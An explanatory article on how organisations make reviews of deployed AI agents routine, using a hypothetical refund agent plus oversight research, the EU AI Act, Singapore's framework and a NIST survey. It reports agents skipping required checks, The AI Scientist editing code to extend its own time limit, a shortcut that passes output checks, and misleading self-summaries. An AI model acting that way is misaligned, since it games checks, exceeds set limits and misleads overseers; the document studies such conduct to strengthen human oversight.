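# How organisations make the review of deployed AI systems routine

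## What it means to make oversight routine

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out through software tools. Agents can browse websites, run code, edit files and, if given access, move money. The organisation that builds an agent is its developer, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is its deployer. A developer that uses its own agents is both. Human oversight means understanding what an AI system is doing and correcting or stopping it when needed. Deployers usually promise this oversight without saying when anyone will do it, and often nobody does it until something has gone wrong.

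Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, issues or declines the refund, and replies. The policy allows a refund only once the warehouse has logged the returned parcel. At some point the agent stops checking the warehouse log and starts accepting the customer's word ("I posted it on Monday"). If it pays 2,000 refunds a week and 97% of these customers did send the parcel, 60 refunds a week go to customers who never sent the goods back.

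If the shop examines its agent only after a complaint, it will be slow to find this out, because none of those 60 customers has a reason to complain. Some customers the agent wrongly refuses will complain, so the shop will mostly learn about errors that annoy customers enough to write a second time. A stocktake may turn up the loss months later, with nothing to connect it to the agent. If two employees instead review some of the past week's cases every Tuesday, including ones that nobody complained about, they have a fair chance of catching the missing check within a week or two, provided they look at more than the finished refunds.

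### Between the instruction and the result

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does. A large language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, which a second layer of software carries out using tools, memory and outside services. The plan can change as the agent meets errors or missing information. The model can misread the goal, and a sound plan can still fail when a tool returns an unexpected result. Whoever sets the goal delegates both the work and the judgement about which procedure to follow. In the refund case, the shop has let the agent decide what counts as proof of a return, probably without noticing.

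One example is The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could cap an experiment's running time. In testing, when experiments ran past the cap, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments run faster.

A second example comes from Passi and Singh's own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing agents on ordinary lab tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies move with a small light on and with it off. The lab's method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's mean, so the final figures fell within the team's tolerance, a result Passi and Singh describe as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".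 The run would have passed a check of the output file alone, and the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

This evidence comes from one laboratory, and the tasks were tests. The fly case shows that errors of method occur and how they stay hidden, but not how common they are in a business. The same kind of error could stay hidden in refunds. Suppose an agent pays refunds without asking the warehouse whether the parcels arrived, and 3% of the refunds are wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 of them with the warehouse should expect to find one or two bad ones, which look like ordinary slips, and about 22% of the time (0.97 to the power of 50) she will find none. If the agent skips the check every time, she can discover this by reading a single trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs, and seeing that the agent never queried the warehouse.

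Traces are long, however. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. If a refund trace were a tenth of that length, the shop's 2,000 refunds would produce about 1.4 million words a week, or some 96 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Passi and Singh advise against relying instead on an agent's own summary of what it did and why, since such after-the-fact explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The refund agent might well write "return confirmed" in its summary when a reviewer could see from the list of tool calls that it had confirmed nothing.

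Reviewers use all this to judge system quality, meaning how well the system does its task in actual use. This includes accuracy, safety, fairness and staying within its permissions. An agent could get every refund right and still open customer records it wasn't permitted to read, or demand more proof from customers who write in broken English.

### Approval, supervision and review

A person can step in before the agent acts, while it is working or after it has finished. The shop might, for example, require an employee to approve any refund above €200 before the agent issues it. Of the three options, only prior approval reliably comes before the money leaves. It also slows the agent down, and an employee who approves eighty requests a day is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

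Supervision during the work means that someone watches the agent run and can halt it. Passi and Singh consider this harder than reviewing the work afterwards, because the supervisor faces the same large amount of detail and has to make sense of it while the agent keeps working. Review afterwards comes too late to stop the refund in question, but the reviewer has time to compare a month of cases. The missing warehouse check is much easier to see across those cases than in any one approval request, which would show a plausible customer and a correct amount.

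(Passi and Singh draw their lines a little differently. They count approval stops as part of real-time monitoring, because the agent is already running by then, and keep a separate category, steering, for the limits and instructions that people set before a run.)

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers by what it acts on. The real-time layer corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. The systemic layer often uses data gathered over days or weeks, and it changes the system, the task or the organisation so that later cases go better. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. A standing weekly review belongs mostly to the systemic layer. They also insist that oversight will not arise by itself, so an organisation has to deliberately assign people to it and train them. They judge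 oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is a much stricter test than whether the reviews took place. The framework is a proposal. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it was usable, but did not measure harm.

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system proposed or did, such as when an employee reverses one of the agent's refusals. It corrects one case. Reflection means looking back together at what the system and its reviewers did, in order to change either. For example, a team might ask why it needed forty overrides for the same reason in a month, and may find that the agent was applying the policy correctly and the reviewers were too generous. Reflection requires a group with some power over how the work runs. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered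 AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the phrase "keeping the organization in the loop" in this context.

### What a routine is

In everyday speech, a routine is something people do without thinking, and older organisation theory took a similar view. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, recounts that James March and Herbert Simon described routines in 1958 as fixed, learned responses to a defined stimulus. Later researchers watched people at work and found that routines involved more variety and effort. In the newer account, a routine is a recognisable sequence of actions that serves some task of the organisation. It recurs often enough for people to know it, and they try to manage it with rules and checklists.

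In the oversight of AI agents, a routine is a pattern of work that several people repeat, on a schedule or after a set trigger, without having to decide each time whether to do it. A complaint can be such a trigger. But a shop that reviews its agent only after complaints has no routine if each complaint starts a new discussion about whether to investigate, who should do it and how far back they should go. In a busy week, the shop refunds the customer and apologises without investigating the agent.

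Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general idea of the routine, which people can describe to a newcomer. The performative aspect is the routine in practice, which they define as "specific actions, by specific people, in specific places and times". People use the general idea to guide, account for and refer to what they do, and what they do creates, maintains and gradually changes that idea.

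The shop's Tuesday team describes its job as "We check fifty refunds." In the first weeks, the two members open all fifty traces. On a Tuesday in late November, one of them is ill and the inbox is full, so the other compares the fifty refund amounts with the order prices, opens only the six traces that look odd, and ticks all fifty as reviewed. Nothing bad happens, and she does the same the next week. When a new colleague joins in January, she teaches him to check a refund by comparing the amount with the order price. The team still describes its job the same way, but it could now go a year without noticing that the agent ignores the warehouse.

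The drift can also add steps to the review. Suppose the new colleague used to work in the warehouse and looks up a few parcels out of curiosity. He finds one missing, the others copy him, and within a month the lookup is part of the review, although no one decided on it. This is why Feldman and Pentland treat routines as a source of change as well as stability.

The written procedure is distinct from both aspects, but Feldman and colleagues note that researchers have long mistaken the document for the routine. They mention Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of an office procedure for filing in triplicate. It had seven clearly defined steps, but it quickly became complicated in real use, and staff had to improvise to make it look, in the end, as if they had followed the sequence. Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, use a failed software implementation to argue that designing the artefacts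 (the forms, the software, the rules) is a poor way to design a routine. A deployer that buys a monitoring dashboard and writes an oversight policy has some artefacts, but its reviews may exist only on paper. Herrmann similarly observes that management rules in general take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice.

The field studies behind this theory looked at work such as hiring and pricing, not reviews of AI agents, but some recent work has begun to apply it to AI. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) starts from the finding that formal rules don't fully describe real work, and recommends that organisations turn the cases where a rule broke down into explicit boundaries for the AI. The shop, for example, would add "the customer says she posted it" to the agent's instructions as an example of what does not prove a return. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026)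 compares the recurring patterns in agents' work to routines, but cautions that agents lack the memory and the knack for repair that people bring to theirs. It also points out that traces make these patterns unusually visible. At the shop, anyone who opens the log can see the agent's shortcut, while the reviewers' shortcut has left fifty ticks that look the same as those from October.

### The review cycle

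Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, which changes what they see when they next monitor it. A standing review spreads this loop over several people and several days. It also needs someone who is accountable for the review and someone who checks on it.

1. The shop names an owner, one person who answers for the agent and can change it or stop it. Without an owner, the Tuesday findings have nowhere to go.
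2. Somebody selects the cases. Fifty out of 2,000 is 2.5%, so a great deal depends on whether the fifty come from a random draw, from the largest sums or from whatever sits at the top of the list.
3. Reviewers, the people who examine an agent's actions or outputs, read the traces, compare them with the policy and write down what they find.
4. Reviewers and owner discuss the findings, including the cases on which they disagreed, and try to work out why the agent skipped the warehouse log. Some events need a closer look of their own, and sooner than next Tuesday. An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss could have become one, but someone caught it or it did no harm.
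5. The group agrees on a corrective action, a change with an owner and a deadline. Here it might be that by Friday the payment tool will refuse to release money without an entry in the warehouse log.
6. The shop retests the agent on the cases it got wrong and on some that it got right, since a repair can break something else. It repeats the test from time to time even when it has changed nothing itself, because of drift: performance can shift when the developer updates the model, when the data change, or when the work does (after Christmas, for instance, when half the returns are gifts and the sender is not the buyer).
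7. Someone outside the Tuesday group, such as an auditor, a board member or a regulator, checks the reviewers. An auditor who picked five of the fifty ticked cases and read the traces for herself would find out in an afternoon what the ticks were worth.

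## Who owns the review, and what authority and time they need

When one of the shop's two reviewers fell ill in late November, the other had fifty traces to review and a full inbox. The traces were about 720 words each, so reading them all would have taken nearly two and a half hours, plus the time to look up parcels. The shop had no stand-in for her colleague, and nobody was responsible for deciding that the inbox could wait. She could have read half the traces and reported the rest as unread, but nobody had told her this was allowed, so she just compared the amounts and ticked the boxes.

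### What the organisation has to arrange

"Keeping the human in the loop" means placing a person in an automated process to check it. Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, argues that this fails unless the organisation makes the checking possible. Managers have to allow people to overrule the AI, train them to do so, and give them time, feedback, and points in the workflow where they can step in. He and Pfeiffer developed the idea from studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when a machine will need repair.

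Herrmann describes seven "reciprocal influences" between management and the people doing the work. They are reciprocal because managers set a rule, staff interpret and adapt it, and managers then have to deal with the result. Here they are with examples, mostly from the refund shop.

1. Managers coordinate who may intervene, how, and under which conditions. Herrmann warns that other people may not know whether an intervention is still active. If a reviewer halts refunds above €200 on Tuesday and tells nobody when she lifts the halt, the evening shift may go on paying them by hand, and some customers will get their money twice.
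2. Managers organise the original task, here answering customers, so that staff can oversee the AI while they do it. Staff need preparation, encouragement and protection, which involves team leaders and the personnel department. A shop that scores employees on cases closed per hour would have to exempt the time they spend overturning the agent's refusals.
3. Interventions affect people elsewhere, who need to hear about them. Herrmann's example is a smart home whose owner temporarily changes how the AI manages energy: the maintenance service has to be able to see the change. At the shop, a hold on refunds will reach the telephone helpline within a day or so, and the helpline staff should know about it before the customers ring.
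4. Technology, markets, contracts and laws change, and an intervention that was right last year can become wrong. If a new law obliged the shop to accept a carrier's receipt as proof of return, a reviewer who still insisted on a warehouse entry would be overturning lawful refunds.
5. Oversight itself needs supervision and quality assurance. If the shop counts forty overrides for the same reason in a month, a colleague can reread ten of them to find out whether the agent's instructions need changing or a reviewer has misremembered the policy. Herrmann makes it a management task to notice such repetition. The rereading works only if the reviewer wrote down her reasons, which is why he wants the overseers' actions to be explainable as well as the AI's. He also wants managers to check that people with a veto have the skill to use it.
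6. Correcting one output and changing the system affect each other. Once the payment tool refuses to pay without a warehouse entry, reviewers waste their time if they keep looking for missing entries in paid refunds. They now have a queue of blocked refunds to look at instead, and the technical team has to tell them so.
7. The task may need a different procedure. Herrmann suggests that employees consider what they would decide before they look at the AI's proposal. A reviewer would read the message, the order and the warehouse log, note "pay" or "refuse", and only then open the agent's answer.

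Herrmann presents a concept and does not test whether organisations that attend to all seven catch more errors. He acknowledges that managers can't assume people want to oversee an AI system on top of their ordinary work, and he leaves open which kinds of recognition would help. He also notes that some tasks go better when people let the AI lead, so more intervention is not always an improvement.

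In his later handbook chapter, Herrmann treats the decision as a question of cost. An organisation can use only AI systems that have proved highly reliable, or it can use less reliable ones that still save work and pay for strict oversight. The refund shop has chosen the second option but hasn't yet worked out how much the oversight costs.

### Three accounts of what a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight. Knowledge covers what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work. Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its output. Control means directing the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing what it did, during or after a run. Intervention depends on the other three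 because people need to know when to step in. In the agent systems they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

A stricter definition comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who combine philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person is effective in this role if and only if she meets four conditions:

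- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A "reject" button that sends a message to an unread mailbox would be what they call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: she can decide for any course of action open to her and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
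- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

They leave words such as "enough" vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot takes different amounts of power and knowledge than overseeing a university admissions tool. The robot's overseer may need a stop button, while for the admissions tool, being able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem may be enough. They do not list competence as a condition because they see it as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions they do list.

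Gaube and colleagues distinguish what overseers need to monitor a system from what they need to intervene. To monitor it, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, which includes having authority, skill, willingness and coordination with other overseers. The intervention must also be feasible in the circumstances, given its cost, the effort involved and the risk of getting it wrong.

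| What the reviewer needs | Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand what the agent is doing | Knowledge, observation | Epistemic access | Available information, noticed and correctly interpreted |
| To be able to change it | Control, intervention | Causal power | Authority, skill, a feasible intervention |
| To be alert and in charge of her own actions | Not a separate component | Self-control | Partly, under attention and awareness of the situation |
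| To want to do it properly | Not a separate component | Fitting intentions | Willingness |

On all three accounts, a person oversees a system only if they both understand it and can intervene. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both of the academic papers, and Gaube and colleagues say that they built their conditions for intervention on the earlier one. Passi and Singh drew on fieldwork with people who test agents, so their overlap with the others carries somewhat more weight. None of the three compared teams that meet the conditions with teams that don't to see which prevented more harm.

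Passi and Singh differ most usefully from Sterz and colleagues on whether the reviewer has to care about the task. Passi and Singh's four components could all be present with a well-informed reviewer who has full access and a working stop button but doesn't care. Sterz and colleagues rule out such a reviewer. They give the example of a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in an AI tool's ranking. Her duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and on research into job design, adds that design cannot eliminate ill intent, but that motivating and satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

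Gaube and colleagues add the burden of acting and the problem of having several overseers at once. They also include performance monitoring in oversight, as part of their systemic layer, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat it as an additional duty that an overseer may have. Gaube and colleagues' wider definition is more practical for a weekly review, because the reviewers who read individual cases are also the people who notice when many of them look alike.

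Gaube and colleagues turned their account into a template for documenting oversight. Four entries describe the work under oversight: the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. Four more describe the task, technology, personnel and organisation of the oversight itself. The last four describe the steps of the oversight process: monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They include how often each kind of monitoring happens and who records the reasons for a decision. An organisation fills in the eight oversight and process entries separately for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers, so a complete template has 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 entries.

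In a trial of the template on a hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other. The refund shop also has two reviewers on Tuesdays. If both have the same fifty cases on their list, each may assume the other has opened the difficult ones.

### Approval by a separate unit

Many organisations already have people who check new software, such as data protection officers and security teams, and may want to have them review AI agents too. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) looked at how well this would work in public bodies. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). All six had attended a certificate course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated.

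The interviewees described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams went to these units when they started a project, began using a new kind of data, moved from trial to internal prototype, or added a feature. The agencies did not generally treat governance as a continuing process after approval. Relations between project teams and these units were often adversarial, and some interviewees reported trimming projects in advance to avoid trouble. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

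Suppose the refund shop had worked like this. Its legal department approves the agent in March, based on a description that says the agent checks the warehouse log before each refund. In September the agent stops checking. This involves no new project, kind of data, stage or feature, so nobody goes back to the legal department, and the March approval still stands even though the agent no longer works as described.

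Sending more events to the separate unit would not solve this. Schmitz and colleagues already consider the burden of communication between the departments prohibitive, and they argue that it would rise steeply because agents produce so many events. The compliance unit also lacks knowledge of the work. A lawyer can judge whether the agent may read a customer's address, but a returns clerk is more likely to notice that "I posted it on Monday" is not proof. Agents also work across departments. The refund agent's work involves customer service, the warehouse and finance, and there may be no department responsible for a fault in the link between two of them.

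Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use an agent to do much of the oversight, with central coordination. Specialist units would still have a role in testing before launch and in occasional audits. They argue that some central oversight has to remain because an agent can influence the judgement of employees who both work with it and oversee it. Interviewees who had worked in mixed steering teams, with compliance specialists inside the project, reported that projects went better.

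Schmitz and colleagues interviewed only six people from one country, recruited through a course on AI. This is a weak basis for generalising, and they say the results do not transfer directly to other administrations. The interviews also dealt with the agencies' existing governance of digital projects, so it is a plausible inference, not a finding, that AI agents would strain that governance further. Employees in the operating departments already had heavy workloads and saw extra duties, such as watching over imperfect digital tools, as a burden. This should worry anybody who wants to move oversight into those departments.

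### What the rules ask of deployers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides the duty of overseeing high-risk systems between their developers and deployers. Article 14 deals mainly with the developer, which the Act calls the provider. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of the 2024 text, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also identify measures that let the deployer carry out this oversight.

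Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't list time separately, but a deployer could hardly claim to support reviewers without giving them time to do the work.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices or machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026).

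A refund agent fits none of the uses just listed, so Articles 14 and 26 probably wouldn't bind the shop. The articles would be much more likely to bind it if it used a second agent to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends dividing responsibility for agents among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may do and how problems are escalated. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set protective rules and attack the system to find its weak points. Users follow the policies and report faults. If an outside company supplies the agent, the deployer should set out each side's duties in the contract and ask for features such as a log of tool calls.

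One of the framework's case studies describes how PwC Singapore, the accounting and consulting firm, uses three cooperating agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the application serves a legitimate need and remains accountable for its responsible use, including whether it has appropriate human oversight. A risk team advises on controls. The unit that built the system watches for changes in the underlying model, and subject specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it. PwC's list of responsibilities doesn't include a deputy for the owner or a number of hours. Because companies supplied these case studies themselves, they show how a firm has divided the work on paper but provide little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

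IMDA also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions in advance, and that organisations regularly audit whether this approval is still effective, for example by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If no supervisor can be reached, the agent's action should fail by default. At the shop, a €900 refund that needed approval at 2 a.m. on a Sunday would wait until somebody was at work. This default is sensible for money, where waiting does little harm, but the shop would have to reconsider it for an agent whose task is to raise alarms.

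### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the February stocktake reveals the missing goods. The managing director asks who was supposed to be watching the agent, and somebody opens the review records. Every refund in the Tuesday sample is marked with a tick and an employee's initials.

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this position in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human worker can similarly take the blame, which shields the system and its designers. Passi and Singh use the term for people who remain formally accountable for an agent while losing sight of how it makes decisions. They describe these people as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

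The definitions in Sterz and colleagues help to say what is wrong with this. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. Effective oversight then amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an organisation denies a reviewer the power to change anything, or the knowledge to see what needs changing, she is not responsible for the result in this sense, whatever her job description says. (They warn that legal responsibility follows other rules.)

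The November reviewer is a less clear-cut case. She marked forty-four traces as reviewed without opening them, which was within her control. But she didn't choose the workload and couldn't make the agent check the warehouse. The definition allows several parties to be responsible for the same risk. Here the shop bears much of the responsibility, because it could have found the time and appointed a stand-in but did neither.

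*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are the participants' own perceptions, and they don't show whom a manager would have blamed. Still, a company that assigns oversight roles without real choices may get reviewers who believe, with some justification, that they have little to do with the outcome.

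Making reviewers more accountable may also have a drawback. Sterz and colleagues expect people who have to explain their decisions to pay closer attention, but they note that a reviewer who must file a report whenever she overrules the system may let a doubtful output pass if she isn't sure she could explain herself well. IMDA suggests written reasons for high-risk actions before a person approves or rejects them. Asking for reasons in both cases at least avoids making approval the easier option.

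### An assignment for the refund agent

Passi and Singh advise deployers to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, require a rerun, inspect traces, escalate a concern or contest an output. They also want organisations to recognise this work as part of the job and provide time and training for it, instead of adding it informally to a full workload. All of this fits on one page for the refund agent (the names are invented).

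| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent; about 2,000 refunds a week |
| Owner | H. Brandt, returns manager. Answers for wrong payouts and wrong refusals. Can change the agent's instructions and limits, order a rerun, revoke its access to the payment tool or switch it off. |
| Deputy | L. Moreau, customer service team leader. Has all of Brandt's powers when Brandt is away or does not answer within an hour. |
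| Reviewers | T. Novak and R. Simmons, 25 cases each. Stand-in: K. Adeyemi, warehouse. All three can open every trace and the warehouse log. |
| Stop authority | Any reviewer, the stand-in, the owner or the deputy can hold refunds without asking first. Only the owner or the deputy can lift a hold. Whoever starts or lifts one tells the helpline and finance at once. |
| Hours reserved | Reviewers: Tuesdays, 9 to 12. Owner: two hours a week. These hours stay reserved in November and December. |
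| Absence | If neither the second reviewer nor the stand-in is available, the remaining reviewer reads her 25 cases and records the other 25 as unread. |
| Escalation route | Reviewer to owner on the same day; at once if customer data or more than €1,000 is at stake. No answer within an hour: deputy. Disagreement about lifting a hold: managing director. Fault in the agent itself: owner to developer, who must supply logs within two working days under the contract. |
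| Check on the reviews | Once a month Moreau rereads five ticked cases and the reasons for five overrides. |

Each of the two reviewers needs three hours a week. Reading fifty traces takes about 145 minutes. If checking the warehouse log and the policy takes another two minutes per case, that adds 100 minutes, for a total of a little over four hours, or about two per reviewer. The third hour is for writing up the findings and discussing them with the owner. With Brandt's two hours, the review takes eight hours a week, a fifth of a full-time post. A shop that finds this too much time can review fewer cases, but it should write down the smaller number.

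Choosing who owns the review is harder. If the shop judges the head of customer service by how fast customers get their money, she has a reason to let doubtful refunds through. The head of finance may prefer to refuse them. An engineer who built the agent knows it best, but would be judging her own work. The returns manager at least answers for both wrongly paid and wrongly refused refunds. But she may also have a conflict of interest if, for example, she promised the managing director that the agent would save two salaries. The reviewers can therefore hold refunds without her consent and take disagreements to someone above her.

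On a five-day week the agent pays 400 refunds a day. If a reviewer stopped it completely, handling these by hand at five minutes each would take employees about 33 hours a day, the work of four people. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an unattractive but real option like this from a pseudo-option. Gaube and colleagues would still count the extra workload against its feasibility, and a reviewer with only a suspicion will hesitate to use it. The shop should therefore add a narrower hold that stops only refunds without an entry in the warehouse log. In the example, this would catch the sixty bad refunds a week and delay some good ones whose parcels are still waiting for a scan. A reviewer could use it on a suspicion without halting all the other refunds.

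Before anyone relies on either hold, somebody should test both on a quiet morning and check with finance that the payments stop. Sterz and colleagues give malfunctioning stop buttons as one example of a pseudo-option.

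## Choosing which of an agent's actions to review

The refund shop's two reviewers have three hours each on a Tuesday, enough to review fifty of 2,000 cases. They could learn about large refunds by opening the fifty largest, or about what makes customers complain by opening the fifty that drew complaints, but neither set would show how often the agent gets an ordinary refund wrong. Whichever cases they pick, they can judge only what the shop has recorded.

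### What the shop has to record

Developers mostly design an agent's log for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined the records that agent systems produce and found that many help a developer reproduce a failure but don't help anyone settle whether an action was allowed. A tool history may show that the agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or who can retract it. At the shop, a trace might show that the agent paid out €64 on 14 October. To judge the payment, a reviewer also needs to know the agent's instructions that day and whether an employee approved it.

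*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build logs that capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own work and protect it against tampering. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, adds the human side. Its AI standard, as quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), calls for the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision. For each refund case, the shop would need roughly this:

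- the customer's message, the order, and the version of the model and instructions in force
- every tool call, with what the agent sent and what came back, including calls that failed
- the decision, the amount and the policy rule behind it
- who approved or overrode it, when, and for what reason
- what happened later, such as a complaint or the parcel's arrival

The shop also needs to record refusals and abandoned conversations. If it stores a trace only when the agent makes a payment or refund, reviewers can't sample cases where the agent wrongly refused a customer.

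The law leaves most of this open. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) lists monitoring by the deployer among the purposes these logs must serve. But the Act sets no format for the log of an agent's session, as *Agentic process evidence* points out, so a deployer could buy a system whose log is lawful but hard to review.

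Logs become harder to use when several agents share a task. If one agent reads the customer's message, another looks up the order and a third makes the payment, and each agent's supplier keeps its own log, the reviewer has to match three logs by their timestamps. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends a single recoverable chain from the request to the final action. The simplest way to create one is to give each request a case number that every agent passes on. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping the chain coherent.

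Traces contain addresses, order histories and whatever else customers write, so the shop shouldn't keep them all for ever. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting what traces are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept. The shop has to weigh these limits against when it will need the traces. If it deletes them after thirty days, staff doing a stocktake in February can't look up what the agent did in September.

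### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of these difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), as report AI 800-4. The survey draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, which adds up to 216, although the report also gives a figure of more than 250 participants. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers sorted statements from notes, chat logs and shared documents into themes. They arrived at six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples from the refund shop.

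| Category | NIST's question | At the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the agent still query the warehouse before it pays? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | What did the agent do when the warehouse log was down on Saturday? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Can a customer tell from the reply why she got no refund? |
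| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Do customers hide instructions to the agent in their messages? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Does it pay within the legal deadline? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do customers who write in broken English get refused more often? |

Reading fifty traces is a reasonable way to check the first and third rows, but it is likely to miss a ten-minute outage or a single attack. To find those, the shop needs automatic checks on every case.

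Participants said the barriers to monitoring included fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure, the difficulty of detecting drift, the cost of human review and the difficulty of scaling it as systems roll out to more users. They also said they lacked trusted standards, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". How often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks remained open questions.

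The choice of cases depends partly on when ground truth, a reliable record of the correct answer, becomes available. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that it is often late, expensive or unavailable. If a customer posted her parcel on Monday, a reviewer on Tuesday can see that the agent paid without checking, but can't yet know whether the parcel will arrive. The shop should therefore check the agent's method on last week's cases and its results on cases from about three weeks ago.

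The NIST report lists problems but doesn't estimate how many deployers have each one. In the largest workshop, about 84 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, and some chose several roles. The literature search ended in June 2025, so the report doesn't cover the past year's experience with agents.

### What each way of choosing cases misses

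An organisation can review every action above a risk limit. A shop that reviews every refund over €200 has no sampling error for those refunds, but it learns nothing about the rest. Sixty wrong refunds of €40 each week would cost it €2,400, and none would be reviewed. A limit in euros also misses harm that has no price, such as an agent opening the wrong customer's records.

Complaints don't reveal wrong payouts, or wrong refusals when the customer doesn't bother to write. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Some users may stop using the system instead of complaining. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) observes that when employees abandon an agent, monitoring tools show only that usage fell, not what went wrong. Complaints are still worth reading because a customer may know something that no trace contains, for instance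 that the courier lost the parcel.

An **alarm** is a rule that picks out cases automatically, such as "refund paid, no warehouse query". It can cover all 2,000 cases with almost no effort, but someone has to think of the rule first. The shop probably wouldn't have written this one before it knew that the agent could skip the check.

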